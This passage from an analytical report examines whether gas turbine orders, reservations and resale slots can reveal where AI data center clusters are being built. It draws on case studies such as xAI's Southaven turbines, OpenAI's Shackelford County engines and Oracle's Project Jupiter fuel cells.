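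More often the reason is an ordinary commercial one. Large projects commonly have their own legal entity to sign contracts, hold permits and borrow money, which limits the parent company's losses if the project fails. Energy Forge One is easy to trace to Chevron now because Chevron has disclosed the connection, but the name alone would not have revealed it.

The longer the chain of companies, the more documents an outsider needs to identify the buyer. Crusoe is the developer of the campus in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI has its first "Stargate" data center, but the air permit names neither company. In the letter *Transfer of Ownership of Longhorn Data Center*, Meszaros (2025), an environmental consultant, informs the state that the permit for the "Longhorn Data Center" has passed to the Abilene Data Center Campus Master Association, and copies two Crusoe employees. Someone looking for OpenAI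 in the state's permit records would need to know about the association or notice who was copied on the letter.

3DTested credits a SemiAnalysis post with the news that the Abilene site had acquired 29 of GE Vernova's 34 MW aeroderivative turbines. If Crusoe was the customer, GE Vernova's records would list a data center developer, but an analyst would still need to know which of its campuses the turbines were for and who was renting it.

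Suppliers can also add intermediaries between the equipment maker and the final user. In February 2026 Baker Hughes (2026) announced that Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that is also developing 42 MW gas turbines, had ordered 25 electric generators. Boom will combine the generators with its turbines and has committed to supply 1.21 GW of these turbines to Crusoe, which builds data centers for other companies. Three contracts therefore separate Baker Hughes from whoever ends up using the chips, and its order list would show only Boom. In this case the press release also named Crusoe, since all three companies had an interest in publicity.

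Each additional company in such a chain is another point where tracing can fail. If each of three links has an 80% chance of being public, and the chances are independent, the probability of tracing the whole chain is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. This calculation is rough because real links are not independent. A single announcement like Chevron's can reveal several at once, and a confidentiality clause can hide several.

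Cloud companies that rent out computing power add another layer between a power plant and the AI developer it serves. In New Jersey, the cloud company Nebius has struggled to obtain an air permit for a 400 MW gas plant, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*. Microsoft agreed in September 2025 to buy $17.4 billion of computing from Nebius in nine stages, seven of which depend on the plant. The permit application identifies Nebius, and the contract connects the plant to Microsoft. But the contract doesn't establish whose AI models will use the computing, because Microsoft can use it itself or sell it to its own customers.

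Orders from leasing companies are even harder to trace. xAI's on-site power involves Solaris Energy, which rents out generating equipment. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) includes the company in its account of xAI's second cluster. A leasing company may order turbines before deciding which client will get which machine. Turbines ordered for no particular client can therefore be supplying an AI company a year later, without any new order at the factory.

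Some permits describe the machines in detail but don't name the customer. ERock, a Houston company, applied to install 3,428 gas engines totaling 1,543 MW in Midland County, Texas. They would power a nearby "third party" until it can connect to the grid. Oil & Gas Watch's *West Texas ranch could host over 3,400 gas-fired engines for power project* (2026) suggests the third party may be a data center. The project's size makes that likely, but identifying the AI company, if there is one, would require another source, such as a land purchase, a grid connection request or the customer's own announcement.

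In other cases, no user exists yet. Pacifico Energy has an air permit for 7.65 GW of gas generation at GW Ranch in Pecos County, Texas, one of the largest that any American regulator has granted. EnergyTech's *Data Center-Focused GW Ranch Project Clears Texas Air Permitting Hurdle* says the project is meant to serve "anticipated future data center load". Until an AI company signs a lease, even complete access to the developer's contracts would not reveal who will use the power.

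## Does a reserved slot become a power plant?

A buyer's name is useful evidence only if the turbine is installed in a plant the buyer builds. The buyer may instead let the reservation lapse, sell the slot, or take delivery of the turbine with nowhere to install it. How likely each outcome is depends on what it costs to cancel and what someone else would pay for the slot.

### What it costs to hold a slot

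Siemens Energy's customers typically pay 10 to 15% of a turbine's price to hold a slot for about six months, according to SupplyChainBrain's *AI Boom Has European Buyers Paying Extra to Secure Gas Turbines*. In August 2026 the company's chief executive, Christian Bruch, gave a range of 10 to 20% (Siemens Energy, *Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). He compared the payment to a down payment that lapses if the customer doesn't buy the turbine.

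Under the draft contract between Maritime Electric and ProEnergy, Maritime Electric would pay $6.24 million to reserve two aeroderivative turbines with a combined output of about 101 MW. If it cancelled, it would lose that payment and owe a cancellation fee of the same size. The total cost would be about $124 per kilowatt, or $124 million for each gigawatt reserved on the same terms. If ProEnergy cancelled, it would only have to return Maritime Electric's payment.

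In exchange, the buyer gets a price that ProEnergy can change only for listed reasons, such as a new tariff or a change in what the buyer orders. A reservation on these terms works like a call option, which gives its holder the right to buy something later at an agreed price. The holder does better by buying the turbine than by walking away if:

**value of the turbine > agreed price − payment already made − cancellation fee**

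A buyer who has paid $15 million to reserve a $100 million turbine has $85 million left to pay. With no cancellation fee, the buyer should go ahead if the turbine is worth more than that. A $15 million cancellation fee would lower the threshold to $70 million.

The holder of a reservation can profit by running the turbine or reselling it. With GE Vernova's average price up nearly 50% in a year, a turbine reserved at $100 million in 2025 might now be worth about $150 million. Even a holder whose data center project has collapsed has good reason to place the firm order, if it can raise the money and find a buyer. When prices are rising, a high rate of conversion from reservations to firm orders is therefore weak evidence that the projects behind them are healthy.

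### How many reservations become firm orders

GE Vernova's customers converted 8 GW of reservations into firm orders in the last quarter of 2025 and 10 GW in the second quarter of 2026. They probably converted no more than about 7 GW in the first quarter of 2026, because the firm backlog grew by 4 GW and the factories shipped roughly 3 GW. Conversions over the nine months therefore probably totaled between 18 and 25 GW.

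Customers held 29 GW of reservations when that period began. If the oldest reservations converted first, 62 to 86% of that 29 GW had become firm orders by June 2026. The actual share is probably lower, because some newer reservations must have converted before older ones. The 63 GW of reservations outstanding in June would take about 19 months to convert at 10 GW a quarter.

Siemens Energy aims for an average of six to 12 months, according to S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026). The company had an order backlog of about 60 GW in March 2026 and expected its orders and reservations to total 90 to 100 GW by the end of September. Because it reports the two separately, the 69 GW backlog it announced for June is probably all firm orders, which would leave roughly 20 to 30 GW of reservations.

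Dividing those reservations by the six- to 12-month target gives 5 to 15 GW of conversions a quarter. Customers ordered 15 GW in the June quarter, so conversions could account for between a third and all of those orders.

More than 90% of Siemens Energy's reservations become contracts, according to SupplyChainBrain, which doesn't explain how the company counts reservations that are still open. Suppose customers make 100 reservations, and six months later 45 have become orders, three have lapsed and 52 are still open. The conversion rate among the 48 settled reservations is 94%, but the final rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 45% to 97%. This problem is smaller at Siemens Energy than at GE Vernova because Siemens Energy's reservations last only about six months and fewer are open at any time.

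On GE Vernova's July call, Strazik said the company doesn't book an order "without a firm pathway to the schedule", including a gas pipeline and a construction contractor. If GE Vernova applies that rule strictly, its firm orders are much better evidence of a plant than its reservations, which require only a payment. The rule would also explain why its reservations take longer to convert into orders.

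### Buyers without a site

Holbrook and colleagues say that some buyers have paid deposits or committed to minimum purchases without having a data center site. They find this mainly with gas turbines, particularly those from GE Vernova and Siemens Energy, which are the easiest to resell. If these buyers hold firm orders with GE Vernova, this is hard to reconcile with Strazik's rule. But the buyers may hold only reservations, or they may have had a credible site when they ordered and lost it later.

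A project can still go ahead when its developer buys turbines before finding a customer. Joulent, the power development arm of the investment firm Engine No. 1, secured turbines years before it had customers, according to Argus' *Early gas turbine bet key to Chevron-Microsoft deal* (2026). Joulent's chief financial officer, Brian Boland, said the early purchases let the company meet a tight schedule, which helped it win the deal with Chevron and Microsoft. In January 2025, neither a site nor a user was public, so from the outside the purchase looked much like the speculative orders that Holbrook and colleagues describe.

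Fermi America also arranged for turbines before it had a tenant, with a worse result. In 2025 it signed a letter of intent with Siemens Energy for three large turbines to be delivered in 2026. Modern Power Systems reported that this brought Fermi's gas equipment, either secured or under letters of intent, to 2.0 GW. Fermi was advertising an 11 GW campus. *Nuclear AI Startup Fermi Promised Land and Ample Power* (Ma and Malik, 2026) reports that Fermi later promised 17 GW and went public at a valuation of $19 billion, but failed to sign any tenants.

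An analyst who counted only Fermi's equipment would have estimated its capacity at 12% of the 17 GW it promised. That estimate would have been far closer than the announcement, but still too high for AI power, since no AI company had agreed to use any of the power. A letter of intent is also weaker evidence than a paid reservation, because it often commits neither side to a sale.

Turbine makers have some control over how many slots speculators can get. SupplyChainBrain reports that Siemens Energy could have sold more slots to data center customers willing to pay extra for speed, but held capacity back for utilities and national power programs. Bruch said data centers accounted for about 20% of the capacity ordered in the June quarter, or 3 GW, slightly less than in the previous quarter because the company was deliberately keeping a balance. A speculator therefore can't always get a slot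 by offering more money, but a data center developer with a real project can also be turned away, because the policy's stated aim is to avoid depending on one kind of customer.

### The resale market

Slots have become valuable enough to trade through slot assignments, which transfer a delivery slot from one buyer to another. In the clearest public example known to Holbrook and colleagues, the new buyer paid 16% more than the turbine's fixed price to get the machine and its slot, or 46% more with all costs included. The new buyer could expect delivery within about two years, compared with about five for a new factory order.

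The sale may have been very profitable for the original buyer. If it paid only a 15% deposit, got that back and kept the whole premium, it made $16 million on $15 million. With a 20% deposit, the return would still be 80%. The return would have been lower if a broker or the turbine maker took part of the premium, or if the buyer had already made further payments. Even so, returns close to these would reward buyers for reserving slots only to resell them.

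Prices for existing turbines vary widely, so one sale is a poor guide to the market. Bot Mutiny's *AI Data Centers Are Buying Used Gas Turbines and Jet-Derived Units* (2026), which summarizes a Reuters report, gives $1.5 to $1.7 million per megawatt for used turbines in good condition and $2 to $2.5 million for new ones. Yet two used 14.5 MW turbines recently sold for $12.5 million, or about $0.43 million per megawatt. New ones would have cost about $35 million and taken five years to arrive.

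Another sale falls between these prices. In May 2026 Hallador Energy (2026), an American power producer, agreed to pay Energy World Corporation, an Australian company, $350 million for about 460 MW of Siemens gas turbines, a steam turbine, generators and other equipment, or $0.76 million per megawatt. An analyst who assumed that Energy World would use the turbines would have been wrong about who would own them, and probably about the country where they would run.

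### How an assignment changes the evidence

An assignment keeps the delivery slot and changes almost everything else that an analyst wants to know. Suppose Cedar Flat Energy, the invented buyer from the earlier example, loses its prospective tenant and assigns its four turbines to a utility in Georgia:

| Field | Before the assignment | After the assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Contracting party | Cedar Flat Energy LLC | A utility in Georgia |
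| Machines | Four 400 MW turbines, simple cycle | The same four turbines, combined cycle |
| Delivery | March and September 2029 | March and September 2029 |
| Site | West Texas | Georgia |
| Likely use | Off-grid AI cluster | Public grid |

An analyst using the old list would expect a large AI cluster in West Texas that nobody is going to build. The analyst could just as easily miss a new cluster if a utility sold its slots to an AI company, because the old list would not show the sale.

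The turbine maker would normally know about an assignment. A consent clause like the one in Maritime Electric's draft also lets the maker refuse a new buyer or ask for changes in return. But a buyer could avoid the clause by selling the company that holds the contract. If an AI company bought Cedar Flat Energy itself, the name on the contract would stay the same. A buyer who takes delivery and then sells the machine, as in the Hallador deal, may not need the maker's consent either.

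Assignments also make cancellations a poor measure of failed projects. When Cedar Flat transfers its slots, GE Vernova's total doesn't change, because the 1.6 GW is still under contract. GE Vernova's customers canceled at most about a tenth of what they signed in the nine months to June 2026, but other projects could have failed without a cancellation if their owners transferred the slots to other buyers.

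### The turbine boom of 2000

The outcome of an earlier US turbine boom is already known. US orders reached 66 GW in 2000, compared with 51 GW in 2025 and 18 GW in the first quarter of 2026, according to figures from S&P Global's energy research group, CERA (*Data center loads drive gas turbine orders to highest level since 2000*, 2026).

CERA's figures almost certainly cover only the United States, although the article doesn't say so. The article discusses demand in the lower 48 states, and the IEA counted 130 GW of orders worldwide in 2025, so 51 GW would be far too low for a global total. It is unclear whether the figures include reservations. If CERA counted reservations in 2025 but only firm orders in 2000, the recent boom would look larger than it is.

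At face value, orders in 2025 were 77% of the 2000 peak. If customers kept ordering at the first-quarter pace, 2026 orders would total 72 GW, 9% above the peak. A single quarter is a weak basis for an annual forecast because a few large deals can dominate it.

Independent power producers led the earlier boom. Regulators had opened wholesale electricity markets to competition, and these companies hurried to reserve turbines before their rivals did, often in bulk and before choosing sites. Then many new plants opened at about the same time and electricity prices fell. Enron's bankruptcy in December 2001 made lenders wary of the whole industry. Developers canceled orders, postponed deliveries, put turbines in storage or sold them. American orders later settled at 11 GW a year or less through 2023.

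Turbine orders in 2000 were good evidence that a wave of construction was coming. American companies completed well over 100 GW of gas plants in the first half of the decade. The orders were a poor guide to many individual projects, because some plants were never built and some owners later sold their turbines or lost their plants to lenders. The orders also did not prove that the country needed so much electricity, since many of the new plants ran far below capacity for years.

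Many of the canceled turbines were firm orders, so even a firm order isn't proof of a plant. Supply contracts can let a buyer cancel without cause for a fee, or suspend work and put a finished machine in storage. The option calculation explains why so many buyers gave up at once. Electricity prices affect every project, so when they fell, a turbine lost value both to the developer who had ordered it and to potential buyers. A resale market makes a reservation safer when one project fails, but it helps little when the whole industry is in trouble.

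A conversion rate above 90% during a boom therefore doesn't show what would happen if AI spending fell sharply. Utilities hold most of GE Vernova's order book and can usually recover the cost of a plant from their customers over decades. Developers whose only prospective customer is an AI company can't do that, so a downturn would probably affect the slots meant for AI first.

Observers disagree about how close turbine orders are to a peak. SemiAnalysis has warned of a temporary peak and sees many more turbines for sale on the secondary market. GE Vernova expects its total under contract to keep growing in 2027, and Siemens Energy said in June that it saw no slowdown. Resale prices may be the best early warning. Bot Mutiny quotes the head of EthosEnergy, a turbine service company, as saying they were still rising in November 2026.

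CERA's forecast also implies a long delay between ordering a turbine and running it. CERA expects the United States to add about 80 GW of gas capacity through 2030, but customers ordered 69 GW of turbines in the 15 months to March 2026. Another quarter at the same pace would push orders above the forecast for the whole period. Many of these turbines will probably start running after 2030, and some may never run.

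### Announced plants and available turbines

Developers plan 189 GW of gas plants mainly for American data centers, but only 9% of that capacity was under construction in August 2026. About 45 GW of planned projects were delayed in six months. Historically, developers have completed only about 30% of proposed gas projects. At that rate, about 57 GW of the 189 GW would be built, though the completion rate for data center projects could be higher or lower.

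Turbine supply alone rules out building most of these plants soon. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie puts worldwide manufacturing capacity at 60 to 70 GW a year, according to Bot Mutiny, so 189 GW is about three years of the world's output. If data centers received 20% of that output, the same share they receive of GE Vernova's gigawatts, they would need 13 to 16 years to get enough turbines. Piston engines and fuel cells can fill part of the gap, and factories are expanding. But many developers who have announced a plant for 2029 with no turbine on order will have to change the equipment, the date or both.

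A developer with a paid slot has solved one of the hardest problems, and has also shown that it can raise money. Both are reasons to expect a higher completion rate than for announcements in general. A rough estimate multiplies three probabilities, of which only the first has any published support:

- The reservation becomes a firm order: 90%, based on Siemens Energy's conversion rate.
- The original buyer keeps the turbine: 80%, an assumption.
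- That buyer completes the plant: 85%, an assumption.

The result is 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.85 = 61%, about twice the historical rate for proposed gas projects. It would fall to the historical rate only if buyers kept and installed a third or less of the turbines they ordered.

If buyers on the resale market also complete 85% of their plants, the turbine has a 0.90 × 0.85 = 77% chance of ending up in a plant. A reserved slot is therefore better evidence that someone will build a plant than that the original buyer will. The chance that the plant will power an AI cluster is lower, because the turbine's new owner may be a utility.

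### Data that would test the prediction

A proper test would follow every reservation from a given year, such as 2025. The turbine maker would have to record whether the customer converted each one, transferred it or let it lapse, and then where the turbine went and who used the power. Reservations still open when the test ended would need their own category, because leaving them out could inflate the conversion rate.

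An analyst would compare the completion rate of slot holders' plants with that of plants of similar size, announced in the same year, whose developers had similar finances but no turbine slot. If the slot holders were richer, their higher completion rate might only show that rich companies finish more projects.

According to Strazik, many customers who reserved heavy-duty turbines in 2025 won't receive them until 2029 or 2030, and a turbine can take 18 months to install and commission after it leaves the factory. It may not be clear until 2031 or 2032 whether those reservations led to working power plants.

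Tracing the turbines ordered around 2000 could answer the question sooner. Manufacturers identify each machine by serial number and often service it for decades, so their records should show where many of those turbines are now. Comparing these locations with the original orders would show what share went into a plant the first buyer had planned, was installed by someone else, or was never used.

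## Do AI clusters need heavy-duty turbines?

A complete history of heavy-duty turbines, from reservation to installation, would still miss the AI clusters powered by other equipment. Piston engines, smaller turbines and fuel cells will probably make up more than half the capacity of the gas plants that data centers build for themselves by 2030. Their main advantage is that they arrive years earlier than heavy-duty turbines.

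### The equipment mix of dedicated plants

The energy data company Enverus forecasts that new American industrial sites will need 29.6 GW of behind-the-meter gas-fired capacity from 2026 through 2030, according to a summary in *Behind-the-meter generation forecast* (Haubert, 2026). Data centers account for 88% of the demand at those sites.

| Equipment | Capacity | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Piston engines | 7.1 GW | 24% |
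| Small and medium frame turbines | 6.2 GW | 21% |
| Fuel cells | 4.8 GW | 16% |
| Everything else, including large frame turbines | 11.5 GW | 39% |

Counting only orders for the largest turbines would miss at least 61% of this capacity. The share missed is probably higher, because the last row may include aeroderivatives and some of the large turbines will come from Doosan. Counting every turbine order at GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi would capture more, because all three also sell smaller models. But it would still miss engines and fuel cells, which make up 40% of the total, and the small turbines that other companies make. The share of plants missed is probably larger than the share of capacity, because a small plant has little use for a 400 MW machine.

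In Global Energy Monitor's count, Martos found that engines also make up 24% of the gas capacity planned mainly for American data centers, or 45 GW of 189 GW. The match is partly coincidence. Her total is more than six times as large as the Enverus forecast because it includes proposals that may never go ahead and plants that also supply the grid.

She also found that engines and simple-cycle turbines together make up nearly half of the capacity planned for data centers, compared with 17% for other gas projects worldwide. Roughly half is therefore left for combined-cycle plants, most of which would need large turbines. But a developer can announce a combined-cycle plant without reserving a manufacturing slot for its turbines, so large turbines are likely to account for a smaller share of the plants that open by 2030 than of those now planned.

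The binding orders that SemiAnalysis tracks have also shifted toward engines, though Holbrook and colleagues don't publish the split. Most early orders were for turbines, so turbines could still account for much of the firm's 75 GW total even if engines now lead new orders. Martos reports a similar shift in data center plans, with engine capacity more than tripling in six months, from less than 15 GW, while the total rose by about 90 GW. Engines made up about 15% of planned capacity in January and at least a third of the capacity developers added by August.

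Some plants combine machines from several makers, so one maker's order list can reveal a plant but not its full size. Meta's 306 MW Socrates South plant in Ohio has 12 turbines from Caterpillar's subsidiary Solar, 15 Caterpillar engines and three Siemens turbines, according to Pandey and colleagues. The Siemens turbines supply only 43 MW, or 14% of the total. In Wyoming, Google plans to pair more than 1 GW of large Mitsubishi turbines with 900 MW of fuel cells, so Mitsubishi's order book would show only about half of that plant's capacity.

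### Delivery time

Engines, smaller turbines and fuel cells typically start producing power 18 to 24 months after a developer commits to them, according to Haubert, while a large combined-cycle plant can take up to 80 months. The longer figure is plausible because S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026) reports delivery times of up to five years, and construction takes about two more. Siemens Energy's wait is three years or more, so the total there would be at least about five years.

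A developer who chose engines in August 2026 could therefore expect power between February and August 2028, while one who joined the queue for a large combined-cycle plant might wait until April 2033.

The table shows the wait for the equipment and the full cost of a plant. The figures for smaller machines date from December 2025 and come from Pandey and colleagues. The cost of the large plant is Martos's assumption.

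| Plant | Wait for equipment | Cost per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|
| Large combined cycle | 3 to 5 years | About $2,000 |
| Aeroderivative turbines | 18 to 36 months | $1,700 to $2,000 |
| Industrial turbines | 12 to 36 months | $1,500 to $1,800 |
| Piston engines | 15 to 24 months | $1,700 to $2,000 |
| Fuel cells | – | $3,000 to $4,000 |

Developers who choose engines for speed pay no more to build them than they would for a large combined-cycle plant, but fuel cells are much more expensive.

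Engine makers can deliver sooner partly because their engines run cooler, at roughly 600 to 700°C, and need far less of the specialized alloy that limits turbine production. Engine makers are also expanding faster. Holbrook and colleagues report that Caterpillar is raising its output of large engines to nearly three times the 2024 level. Utilities rarely want these engines, so data centers face less competition for them.

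The difference was already visible in orders in early 2026. The investment bank Jefferies, in research summarized by Latitude Media, expected customers to have booked more than 90% of large turbine capacity for 2028 and 70% for 2029. For the smaller equipment that data centers use behind the meter, it expected about 65% and 33% for the same years. That equipment may not have stayed available for long, since SemiAnalysis counted about 20 GW of new orders in the following quarter.

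### Spare capacity, load swings and permits

Small units also make backup cheaper. Haubert puts the capacity needed for reliable power at as little as 1.1 times demand for engines and fuel cells, against roughly 1.5 times for large frame turbines. For example, a data center that needs 800 MW could run on two 400 MW turbines, and a spare would bring the total to 1,200 MW, or 1.5 times demand. Pandey and colleagues give a higher figure for engines at a small site. Their example 200 MW data center has 26 engines of 11 MW each, or 1.4 times its demand, because the operator keeps several in reserve for maintenance and runs the others below full power.

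Pauses in AI training runs can also sharply raise a gas turbine's emissions of nitrogen oxides and carbon monoxide. The burners that keep these emissions low in modern turbines work properly only above about half of full output, or about 35% with upgrades, and demand can drop below that level during a pause. A plant with hundreds of engines can switch some off and keep the rest at an efficient load. Both kinds of plant usually still need batteries or flywheels for swings in demand that last a fraction of a second.

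Air permits are easier to get for fuel cells than for engines. In the United States, a simple-cycle plant generally needs a full federal review if it could emit more than 250 tons of a pollutant in a year. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that a plant emitting 0.10 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour would reach that threshold at about 259 MW. For combined-cycle plants the threshold is 100 tons, which a plant with the same emission rate would reach at about 104 MW. A gigawatt of engines or turbines would be well over either threshold. Fuel cells emit much less, so a large installation can qualify for a simpler permit.

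### Southaven: 41 small turbines

xAI's plant in Southaven, Mississippi, supplies its Colossus 2 cluster just across the state line in Memphis. The civil rights organization NAACP (2026) alleges in a court complaint that xAI installed and started 27 turbines there between August and December 2025 without the required permits. Mississippi classed the trailer-mounted machines as temporary and let xAI run them for up to a year without an air permit.

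In March 2026 the state's permit board approved 41 permanent turbines to replace the 27, as Mississippi Free Press' *Mississippi Permit Board Grants xAI’s Request for 41 Southaven Gas Turbines* reports. The permanent plant's planned capacity is 1.2 GW, as much as a major power station, but its turbines average about 29 MW each and none are heavy-duty. xAI has also bought heavy-duty turbines from Doosan, but the first wasn't ready to ship until October 2026, more than a year after the first turbines arrived in Southaven.

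Southaven also shows that mobile equipment can be hard to count even when its location is known. In May 2026 the NAACP asked for an injunction after learning that xAI had increased the number of temporary turbines to 33. State regulators then confirmed 46, according to Our Tupelo's *xAI now has 46 gas turbines without air permits*. The legal basis for running them may not last, because in November a federal court refused to dismiss the NAACP's lawsuit, according to *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit* (Ireland, 2026).

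### Shackelford County: more than 500 engines

OpenAI will use the off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas. VoltaGrid is supplying the campus's 2.3 GW plant, which consists of about 540 INNIO Jenbacher engines. None of these generators were ordered from the three big turbine makers.

Pandey and colleagues date the order to October 2025, and by September 2026 Holbrook and colleagues expected the campus to start operating imminently. Eleven months is much shorter than the typical 18 to 24. VoltaGrid may already have had engines on order, and the campus can open before all of them are running.

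The campus also supports Haubert's low estimate for spare capacity. Its computing equipment draws 1.4 GW, and overhead raises peak demand to between 1.96 and 2.1 GW, so the plant's capacity exceeds that peak by 10 to 17%. However, the engines need frequent maintenance. If each one needs a minor service every 2,000 running hours, running the whole fleet all year requires nearly 2,400 services, or about 45 a week.

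### Project Jupiter: from turbines to fuel cells

Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico, which will run 1.3 GW of computing equipment for OpenAI, changed its generating equipment because of air permits. In November 2025 the developer applied for two separate power plants, East and West. The West plant would have had 34 GE and 20 Mitsubishi turbines totaling 1,677 MW, or about 31 MW each.

The developer planned to keep each plant just under the 250-ton threshold by restricting how much it ran. The East plant could have emitted 521 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, and the developer asked for a cap of 248.9. The state's environment department concluded it couldn't enforce a cap so close to the threshold, and the developer lowered both caps to 245 tons. The public then sent about 7,155 comments, and the state agreed to hold a hearing. In April 2026 the developer withdrew both applications and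 switched to 2.45 GW of Bloom Energy fuel cells, which should emit about 37 tons a year.

At the December 2025 prices, 2.45 GW of fuel cells would cost roughly $2.5 billion to $5.6 billion more than the same capacity in aeroderivative turbines. The developer was apparently willing to pay more for an easier permit, but it still faces delays. In September the New Mexico Supreme Court refused to lift its suspension of the new permit proceeding. The pipeline was also late, and Holbrook and colleagues expected the first gas in April or May 2027.

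The fuel cells can't respond to sudden changes in demand on their own, so they rely on supercapacitors, which store small amounts of electricity and release it almost instantly. Supercapacitors are also untested at the scale Project Jupiter would need, about 1.6 GW. The largest existing installation that Holbrook and colleagues cite is 58 MW.

The original plan for the West plant used turbines from two of the three big makers. If the developer had already bought them, a full list of those makers' orders could have revealed the project. That list would now be misleading, because the campus no longer plans to use those turbines and someone else may get them.

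### Doosan and other turbine makers

A Korean report from September 2026 that Doosan had overtaken Siemens Energy in the United States is correct, but only for orders of large turbines in the first half of 2026. Herald Economy's *‘가스터빈 다크호스’ 두산에너빌, 美 시장서 전통 강호 獨에 압승 [비즈360]* (2026) cites data from McCoy, whose turbine figures the IEA also uses. American customers ordered 29 gas turbines of 215 MW or more in that period: 13 from GE Vernova, eight from Mitsubishi, seven from Doosan and one from Siemens Energy.

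Doosan's seven turbines are almost certainly the seven it announced in March for one American data center. If that customer had chosen Mitsubishi, Doosan would have had no American orders in those six months. Siemens Energy is still far larger, with 15 GW of orders worldwide in the June quarter alone.

The order still matters for anyone using turbines to look for AI clusters. The three big makers received 76% of these American orders, compared with about 90% of heavy-duty orders worldwide since 2015. The largest gap in their lists is 2,660 MW of turbines for a data center whose owner is unknown.

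Also tracking Doosan would close most of that gap. Doosan plans to raise its output to 12 turbines a year by 2028. At 380 MW each, that is about 4.6 GW, roughly a fifth of the 24 GW that GE Vernova plans to produce that year. Doosan can take some large AI projects from the three companies, but it can't replace any of those companies soon.

The McCoy count also suggests that large machines are a smaller part of American demand than the backlogs imply. The 29 turbines it recorded in six months total roughly 12 GW, at about 400 MW each. S&P Global's research group CERA counted 18 GW of American turbine orders in the first three months alone. Unless CERA's figure includes reservations or the output of steam turbines, at least a third of those orders must have been for smaller gas turbines.

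Other manufacturers are also finding customers. Italy's Ansaldo Energia will supply eight turbines for Pacifico Energy's Texas data center project, with first deliveries in 2027, according to Modern Power Systems' *Ansaldo returns to US market with Texas gas turbine order*. China's Dongfang Electric shipped three heavy-duty turbines to Kazakhstan in November 2025, which Caixin Global's *China’s Power Equipment Makers Ride AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026) calls the first export of Chinese-developed units. These were only 50 MW models, and Jiemian's *Global gas turbine capacity shifts toward China as demand surges* describes Chinese makers as still behind in larger ones.

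### When heavy-duty turbines still make sense

A plant that will run for decades has a good reason to use large turbines in combined cycle, because it burns less gas. Suppose a simple-cycle plant turns 40% of its fuel's energy into electricity and a combined-cycle plant turns 60%. The first needs about 8.5 million British thermal units (MMBtu) of gas per megawatt-hour, and the second needs about 5.7. If gas costs $4 per MMBtu, the annual saving for each gigawatt of constant output is:

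**2.84 MMBtu × $4 × 8.76 million megawatt-hours = about $100 million**

Over 20 years that comes to $2 billion, which is a lot of money for a company that sells electricity under a long contract but matters much less to an AI company. If each gigawatt of computing equipment brings in $100 billion a year, $100 million is about nine hours of revenue. Waiting one extra month for a more efficient plant would cost more than the plant could save in decades.

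When smaller machines already power a cluster, an order for a heavy-duty turbine is good evidence of a permanent campus. But the cluster may have been running for years by the time the large plant opens.

Temporary power can also last for years, and Jefferies expects some of these arrangements to continue for up to ten. It estimates that a piston engine can run for 40,000 to 80,000 hours before its first major overhaul. An engine running 80% of the time would reach that point in about 6 to 11 years. A developer who intended to replace the engines with a combined-cycle plant could put off the decision until well into the 2030s.

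The size of a large campus also favors large turbines. A 4 GW campus can run on ten 400 MW turbines plus one spare, so it needs to install only 1.1 times its demand, the same ratio that Haubert gives for engines. A second spare for maintenance raises the ratio to 1.2. The campus would also avoid servicing about a thousand engines.

Project Star, the Korean-backed plant in Texas, suits heavy-duty turbines because generating its 6,472 MW with engines like those in Shackelford County would take more than 1,500 machines. 홍 reports that the whole plant should be running in 2032. No supplier had been chosen by October 2026, and current waits are three to five years, so the 2029 date for the first phase probably depends on finding turbines that someone else has already reserved.

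The turbine queue should therefore be most useful for finding permanent campuses of several gigawatts that will open around 2030 or later. It would miss most clusters that need power within two years and many clusters smaller than about 1 GW. Clusters that rely on a utility would appear in the queue only under the utility's name, if at all.

### Avoiding the three makers on purpose

A company or government that wanted to keep a cluster out of the three makers' records could do so at little extra cost. Engines are already common, arrive sooner and cost about the same to build, so choosing them wouldn't look suspicious. The builder could also rent mobile turbines, buy used ones or pay a company like VoltaGrid to supply the electricity. Another option is to buy from a Chinese manufacturer such as Jereh, an oilfield services company that won a $341 million order for gas turbine generators for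 American data centers in March 2026 (Tang 2026, *China's Jereh Rises After Landing USD341 Million Gas Turbine Generator Order*).

A single order for a gigawatt-scale cluster would still stand out to an engine maker. INNIO could produce 3.5 GW of engines a year in 2025, so the 2.3 GW plant in Shackelford County would take about two-thirds of that capacity. A builder trying to avoid notice could split the order. SemiAnalysis found 22 manufacturers with large off-grid data center orders, and 2.3 GW divided equally among them is about 105 MW each, an unremarkable order for any of them. An investigator would need records from most of these companies and would have to recognize that apparently unrelated buyers were acting together.

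Splitting the engine order among 22 makers would not reduce the amount of gas that has to reach the site. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that 150 million cubic feet of gas a day can run about 750 MW of engines. At that rate, the Shackelford County campus would need roughly 400 million cubic feet a day at full load, or two-fifths of the capacity of the 36-inch pipeline planned for Entergy's plants in Louisiana. An investigator could look for large new pipeline connections without knowing who made the generators, although that search would also miss a cluster running on coal, nuclear or grid power.
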